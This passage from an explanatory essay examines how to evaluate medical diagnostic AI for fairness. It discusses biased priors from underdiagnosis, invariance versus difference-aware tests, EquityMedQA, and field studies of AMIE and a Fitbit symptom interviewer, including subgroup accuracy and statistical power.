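The mistake can perpetuate itself. Among 1,000 people in group B with the complaint, 300 have the disease. If 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have the sign (a likelihood ratio of 3), then 180 sick and 140 healthy people have it. The system recommends a test for none of these 320. If doctors keep finding 100 of the 300 cases in other ways, the records will still show a 10% disease rate, and a new system trained on them will make the same recommendation. Checking the system against the same records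 wouldn't reveal the problem, because those records list the other 200 sick people as healthy.

Records that miss fewer cases than this can still reverse the decision. A patient with the sign reaches the 40% threshold if the prior is at least 18%. Since the real prior in group B is 30%, the recommendation is wrong if the records contain fewer than about 60% of the real cases. Underdiagnosis of anorexia in men, or in people from ethnic minorities, could well be that severe, so a model that learned its priors from psychiatric records might underestimate the risk. A developer who wants to use group-specific priors should take them from studies that examined everyone, including people whom doctors had not suspected of having the disease.

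### Is the same answer the right standard?

Identical treatment is still the usual standard. In *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), for example, the pronouns in medical questions are changed and the model's reasoning is supposed to stay the same. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and classed 32 as favouring models that ignore differences between groups. They attribute the popularity of such tests partly to convenience, since a tester can swap the group and count the changes without considering history or context.

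A better argument for identical treatment is that medicine has often been wrong about which differences matter. For years, a widely used formula for kidney function gave black patients an estimate about 16% higher than white patients with the same blood test result. An estimate of 54, below the usual cut-off of 60, became 63, so the same blood test result could indicate kidney disease in a white patient but not in a black one. Medical bodies now recommend formulas that leave out race. Identical treatment would have prevented this error, and making it the default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat groups differently.

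A default allows exceptions, and some testers build them in. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) restricts its test to tasks in which race should make no difference, on the grounds that enforcing equal rates elsewhere can mean ignoring relevant clinical features. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show what a rule without exceptions would cost. If a system diagnoses a disease equally often in two groups, its error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ must satisfy

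$$e_0 + e_1 \geq |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the shares of people who really have the disease. With shares of 30% and 10%, the error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points. If the system diagnoses 20 people in every 100 from each group, for instance, it misses at least 10 sick people in group A and wrongly diagnoses at least 10 healthy people in group B.

In one of their experiments, on Dutch census data, removing information about group membership from a model's internal representation made the model less accurate. The chance that it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one fell from 90% to 71%. The gap in error rates between groups also grew, from 0.05 to 0.31. This is strong evidence against removing every trace of sex or race from a model, but weaker evidence against swapping labels. A system can ignore the word "woman" and still diagnose a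 disease more often in women because their symptoms differ.

Wang, Phan and colleagues want models to recognise differences when they are relevant, and wrote 16,000 questions to test this. In half of them, one of two groups is the right answer, and in the other half the right answer is that the groups don't differ. They use two measures:

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A + B + C} \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A + D + E}$$

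When the groups differ, $A$ is the number of times the model picks the right group, $B$ the number of times it picks the wrong one, and $C$ the number of times it answers that there is no difference. When the groups don't differ, $D$ and $E$ count the times it picks one group or the other. A model that always answers that there is no difference scores 0 on DiffAware. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

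GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on these measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered DiffAware. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that they were not. The questions cover subjects such as law, religion and jobs, but Wang, Phan and colleagues left out medical reasons for different treatment. The results are therefore a reason to check medical AI for the same fault, but they are not evidence that medical AI has it.

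The fault may also be fixable. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that models can often recognise relevant differences between groups but treat the groups the same because it is simpler. They had ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a difference was relevant before answering the question. This gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. However, correcting a model's first decision did not always improve its final answer. A diagnostic system could use the same two steps, although Zhang and colleagues did not test them on medical cases.

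Recognising differences is risky mainly because somebody has to decide which ones are relevant, and the kidney formula shows that experts can get this wrong. *Instability Floors* (2026) lists before the test which differences are acceptable and in which direction. If a patient speaks limited English, for example, earlier follow-up and more referrals are acceptable, but later follow-up and fewer referrals are not. Insurance must never affect pain relief or urgency. Setting the rules in advance prevents testers from excusing an awkward result afterwards. These rules are weaker, though, because the researchers chose all the directions themselves, without asking clinicians to judge them.

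### Can a tester change only the patient's sex?

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a more fundamental objection to counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a decision would be the same had the person belonged to another group. This test treats sex as a trait that causes other things, such as career choices. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category.

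They compare it with being Catholic. Belief in the Pope's authority is part of what Catholicism is, so it makes little sense to ask what effect Catholicism has while holding fixed everything Catholics believe and do. Similarly, other people's expectations of women are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society. If doctors tend to put women's chest pain down to anxiety, a woman may learn to describe it differently. Giving Jane the same words as John removes part of what the tester wanted to study.

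The best reply is that a rewrite test changes a text, not a person. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves accept that someone could tell a decision-maker that a particular Catholic doesn't attend Mass and then observe the decision. A tester can likewise replace "John" with "Jane" and see whether the software's answer changes, without any theory of what sex is. This defence is convincing, but it also limits what a pass can mean. A system whose answers don't depend on the name may still serve women badly if they describe a heart attack in words the system handles poorly. Khan and Paasche-Orlow acknowledge this limit in their study. If the answer does change, the tester still needs a medical and moral argument to show that the change is unfair.

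### Asking whether the ideal answers differ

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, made that judgement part of the test. They published EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 medical questions designed to provoke biased answers, and used it to test Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. Two of its seven datasets contain pairs of questions that differ in the patient's identity or circumstances. Some pairs should get the same answer, such as questions about estimating kidney function in patients of different races. Other pairs should get different answers because the change is medically relevant. For example, moving the patient to another country can change which infection is most likely.

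For each pair, physicians and health equity experts judged whether the ideal answers differ, how the model's actual answers differ, and whether the answers indicate bias. Combining the first two judgments gives four possibilities.

| | Actual answers have the same content | Actual answers have different content |
|---|---|---|
| **Ideal answers are the same** | Consistent, though both may be wrong | Possible bias |
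| **Ideal answers differ** | The model may have missed a relevant difference | The difference may be right or wrong |

A plain invariance test treats every pair as if it belonged in the top row, where the answer should stay the same. Including pairs from the bottom row also catches a system that keeps its answer when it should change it. AMIE's filter could not catch this error because it checked whether a disease was plausible for the rewritten patient, not whether the best answer had changed.

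On the manually written pairs, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of ratings and equity experts in 18.3%. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the actual answers differed in content. Differences in content had no clear relationship with reported bias when raters thought the ideal answers should differ, which makes sense because the actual answers can differ in the wrong way.

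A single rater's opinion is a poor standard for judging a system. The raters often disagreed about whether the ideal answers should differ at all. Agreement was 0.28 among physicians and −0.07 among equity experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. In a separate set of questions, most raters reported no bias in answers that recommended outdated race-based kidney formulas.

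A panel of doctors could instead agree on the ideal answers before seeing any output, including how far and in which direction the answers may differ. Pfohl and colleagues ask whether the ideal answers differ but not how, so their form has no separate place to record that a system changed its answer in the wrong direction. For John and Jane, the panel might accept a heart attack being one place lower on Jane's list, but no difference in how soon they should get help.

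## From simulated to real patients

A panel of doctors can agree on how a system should answer invented patients like John and Jane, but stable scores on these patients are useful mainly if they predict what happens when real people use the system. Real people decide for themselves what to mention and whether to follow the AI's recommendations.

### Real people with invented illnesses

In a preregistered study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues had 1,298 members of the public work through medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

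Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, they did no better than the control group.

These participants were relaying cases they had read, although *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes them as conveying their own problems. Someone who has only read about a pain under the ribs may forget to mention where it is, which a person in pain is less likely to do, but real patients may be frightened or embarrassed. The 34.5% is therefore not an estimate of how real patients would do.

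*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop largely to incomplete or misrepresented information. In one transcript, for example, a participant whose scenario described gallstones told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, could cause vomiting and seemed to follow takeaway meals. The message left out where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

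Missing information explains only part of the drop. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, about twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. Very roughly, 30 percentage points were lost before the model named the condition, and another 30 between the model's reply and the participant's answer. AMIE's rewriting test could detect only the first kind of loss, because the auto-rater scored AMIE's list of diagnoses, not what a patient would conclude from it.

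The study also found the kind of instability that tests with rewritten scenarios are meant to detect. Two participants sent very similar messages describing a bleed around the brain. The AI told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models. These simulated users named a relevant condition in about 60% of cases, far more often than people did, and their results did not predict the human results well. Other research suggests why. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users of general chatbots disclose more than real users and are easier to satisfy. In *The Average Patient* (2026), simulated psychiatric patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total score on a questionnaire.

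*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study of simulated customers in which groups differed less than they do in reality. This is the more worrying result for fairness tests, because if patient agents have the same fault, an AI doctor could treat all of them equally well and still serve some real groups worse.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* tested a newer version of AMIE on real patients between April and November 2025 at a large primary care practice in Boston, part of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then on the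 faster Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A physician watched every conversation through a shared screen and had to stop it if someone was at risk of harm, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if its advice might be clinically harmful, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 completed conversations needed stopping. In three cases the physician added something: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

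This is a good safety record, but the patients were at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare failures. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have affected what they wrote.

Two patients did not attend their appointments. For the other 98, a panel of doctors read the medical records eight weeks later and determined the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first for 55 patients (56%), in the top three for 73 (74%) and in the top seven for 88 (90%). A test had confirmed the final diagnosis in only 46 cases. The other 52 diagnoses rested on a clinician's judgement, and many of the clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions before the visit, which may partly explain why some of their diagnoses matched AMIE's.

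Other doctors, who did not know which output was which, compared AMIE's output with that of the clinicians who saw the patients. They considered the two lists of diagnoses equally good in 67 cases, preferred the clinician's in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. They considered the management plans equally good in 47 cases, preferred the clinician's in 26 and preferred AMIE's in 25. The clinicians' plans scored significantly higher for practicality and cost. The clinicians could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, which gave them important advantages.

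AMIE did much better in this study than Bean's results might suggest, but the two studies measured different things. AMIE led the interviews here, and the team scored its list of diagnoses instead of asking patients what they thought was wrong. The study also can't confirm that AMIE's scores stay stable when scenarios are rewritten, because it tested a different version of AMIE and each patient's case appeared in only one form.

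Real patients in the study rated AMIE's conversations somewhat lower than actors had in earlier studies, and fewer than half felt that it seemed honest or would keep their information confidential. Actors have nothing private to protect, so simulated consultations can hardly show whether distrust makes patients withhold information.

### Who was missing from the clinic study

The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Of the eligible patients, 140 agreed by phone to take part, 114 signed the consent form and started a session, and 100 completed it. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, an account on the clinic's online portal, and a medical record that listed English as their primary language. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint was about mental health.

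These rules probably left out many of the people who would find a text chat hardest. More than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60, but only 39% of the participants were 50 or older. The supervising physicians noticed that older patients often needed more time, partly because they typed slowly and had long medication lists. Broken English substantially lowered accuracy for the simulated patients in MedRoundsQA, but the clinic study can't show whether it does so for real patients. *AI Triage in Primary Care* cites reviews of symptom checkers in which the software's advice often differed from clinicians' assessments, particularly for people using a language other than their own.

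Two patients had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy and a mental health problem, neither of which matched the reason recorded for their appointment. A scenario would have missed this mismatch. Patients often keep things back from human doctors too. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a study of 35 consultations in British general practices in which only four patients raised everything they wanted to discuss.

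The clinic study doesn't report AMIE's accuracy by race, sex, age or language, and most of the groups were too small for a useful comparison. The percentages in the paper correspond to about 48 white patients, 25 black, 8 Hispanic and 5 Asian. Suppose AMIE's top-3 accuracy was 75% for both black and white patients. The 95% confidence interval on the difference would then extend this far in each direction:

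$$1.96 \times \sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 \times \left(\frac{1}{48} + \frac{1}{25}\right)} \approx 0.21$$

Even if accuracy in the sample had been identical, the true gap could still be 21 percentage points. A study of this size has a good chance of detecting a gap only if it is about 30 points or more. Detecting a gap between 80% and 70% accuracy four times in five would take about 290 patients in each group. We can learn almost nothing about AMIE's accuracy for Asian patients, since it could be as low as 48% even if AMIE had been right about all five in the sample.

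Larger groups make such comparisons possible. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT-4o assigned the correct urgency to 75.9% of 721 girls and 76.3% of 784 boys, a difference of 0.4 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4 points. That study didn't involve conversations with patients. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial with the American healthcare provider Included Health. The trial might recruit enough patients to compare groups.

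### Fourteen thousand people with a Fitbit app

The largest field study so far to report diagnostic accuracy for different groups is by Breda and colleagues, also from Google. They offered an experimental AI interviewer to American users of the Fitbit health app between June 2025 and April 2026. The interviewer ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, as did the version of AMIE in the rewriting test. About 40,000 people enrolled, 13,917 completed a conversation, and 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. The researchers compared these reported diagnoses with the AI's list of diagnoses.

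The AI's first five diagnoses included the correct one in 72.6% of these real cases, compared with 91.5% on 50 written vignettes. The two sets contained different cases, so poor communication may not explain the whole gap. The auto-rater also scored the real cases somewhat more generously than the clinicians who checked it.

Breda and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of five versions of the interviewer. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked a series of questions before giving their final list of diagnoses. All four were significantly more accurate than the user-led version. The two that followed the standard questions medical students learn had a combined accuracy of 77.5%, and the two that chose their own questions had 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

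This fits the finding from simulated patients that much depends on what the AI asks. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) points out that people often don't know which details matter. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), six of 15 people who described symptoms to chatbots were worried about leaving something out. One said, "I'm just scared of missing out some details".

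To compare groups, Breda and colleagues added 1,509 people from a general survey panel who had also reported a diagnosis. The AI was somewhat more accurate for older people, slightly more accurate for women, and more accurate for people with advanced degrees. It was also slightly more accurate for people who felt confident finding health information online, but not for those who considered themselves good at understanding it. Breda and colleagues call the effects subtle and the performance mostly consistent, but they show the accuracies only in a chart and report no margins of error, so the consistency is hard to judge.

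The education result matches the direction of the 7-to-8-point gap among simulated patients in MedRoundsQA, but it is a weak check on that study. It comes entirely from the survey panel, whose members answered a fixed questionnaire that the researchers then formatted as a chat. The AI could not ask follow-up questions, which might have narrowed or widened the gap. Only 27 of the panel members with a diagnosis had not finished high school, so the accuracy for that group alone has a margin of error of about 16 points.

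The paper doesn't report accuracy by race, although the survey panel included 1,059 white and 230 black people with a reported diagnosis. By the same calculation as for the clinic, comparing the two groups would give a margin of error of about 6 points, compared with the clinic's 21. The comparison couldn't rule out a small gap, but it would be among the most informative results on race from people describing their own illnesses. Breda and colleagues would only need to group their existing results by race.

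### Who finishes the chat and who follows the advice

Researchers can also use field data to study questions other than whether the AI's diagnosis was correct. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) studied 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free website that recommends how urgently to seek care. They work for Infermedica, which runs the site. Visitors could choose between a questionnaire and a chat based on a language model.

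Most users of both the chat and the questionnaire were female, and only about 1% were aged 75 or over. A test with equal numbers of simulated men and women of all ages would therefore represent a very different population from the site's users. Only 54% of those who started the chat finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. The results exclude people who gave up, so if those with poor English or little patience leave early, the system will look better than it is. In a simulation, by contrast, the patient agent normally continues until the consultation ends.

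Many users did not intend to follow the advice. Just under a third of those who completed the chat answered a question about their plans. Among these respondents, 85% of those advised to care for themselves at home intended to do so. But only 171 of the 723 advised to go to the emergency room (24%) planned to go, and only 39 of the 339 advised to call an ambulance (12%) planned to call one. Symptomate may well have been too cautious in some of these cases, and people don't always do what they say they will, but these figures are still low enough to matter for fairness.

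Suppose a system correctly advises 90 of every 100 emergency patients in each of two groups to go to hospital. If 40% of the patients who get this advice follow it in one group and 20% in the other, 36 people in the first group reach hospital and 18 in the second. A rewriting test would show no difference in the advice. The developer might need to explain the danger differently to the second group, or help them with transport or costs.

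### The same patient in two versions

Comparing groups of real patients has its own weakness, because the groups contain different people with different illnesses. In the Fitbit study, top-5 accuracy was 90% for mental health problems but only 60% for endocrine, metabolic and kidney disorders. If one group's share of mental health cases were 10 percentage points higher than another's, and its share of endocrine, metabolic and kidney cases 10 points lower, its overall accuracy would be about 3 points higher even if the AI treated everyone alike. Such differences could easily explain the slight advantage for women.

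Missed diagnoses can also distort the comparison, as they do in medical records. Breda and colleagues relied on diagnoses that people reported receiving, and only 9% of those who completed a conversation reported one. Men made up 31% of all participants but 23% of those with a reported diagnosis.

Rewriting scenarios avoids the problem of comparing different people and lets testers create as many patients as they need. Five of the 98 patients in the clinic study were Asian, but a tester could write an Asian version of all 98. Testers can also include emergencies, which the clinic study had to leave out, because a mistake about a simulated heart attack harms nobody.

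Transcripts from field studies let testers combine the two methods. Breda and colleagues gave their 2,737 saved conversations and survey answers to newer Gemini models and asked for a new list of diagnoses, which was only slightly more accurate. A tester could change the patient's stated sex or race before giving the transcripts to a model, and use paraphrased transcripts as a baseline. The resulting counterfactual pairs would keep the vague dates, digressions and omissions of real patients.

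The tester would have to look for other clues, such as a mention of a husband or a pregnancy, and leave out cases where the change makes no medical sense. Breda and colleagues also point out that a saved transcript can't show how a newer model would have conducted the interview. For the same reason, the method couldn't show whether the AI would have asked a woman different questions if it had identified her as a man.

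Testing with rewritten scenarios would still help explain a gap in field results. Suppose an AI correctly diagnoses 78% of women and 72% of men, but its accuracy is only 1 percentage point higher when the same transcripts describe the patient as a woman rather than a man. The other 5 points would come from differences between the women and men in their illnesses, what they wrote, what the AI asked them, or how reliably their doctors had diagnosed them. Hiding the patient's sex when the AI makes its diagnosis would not reduce those 5 points.
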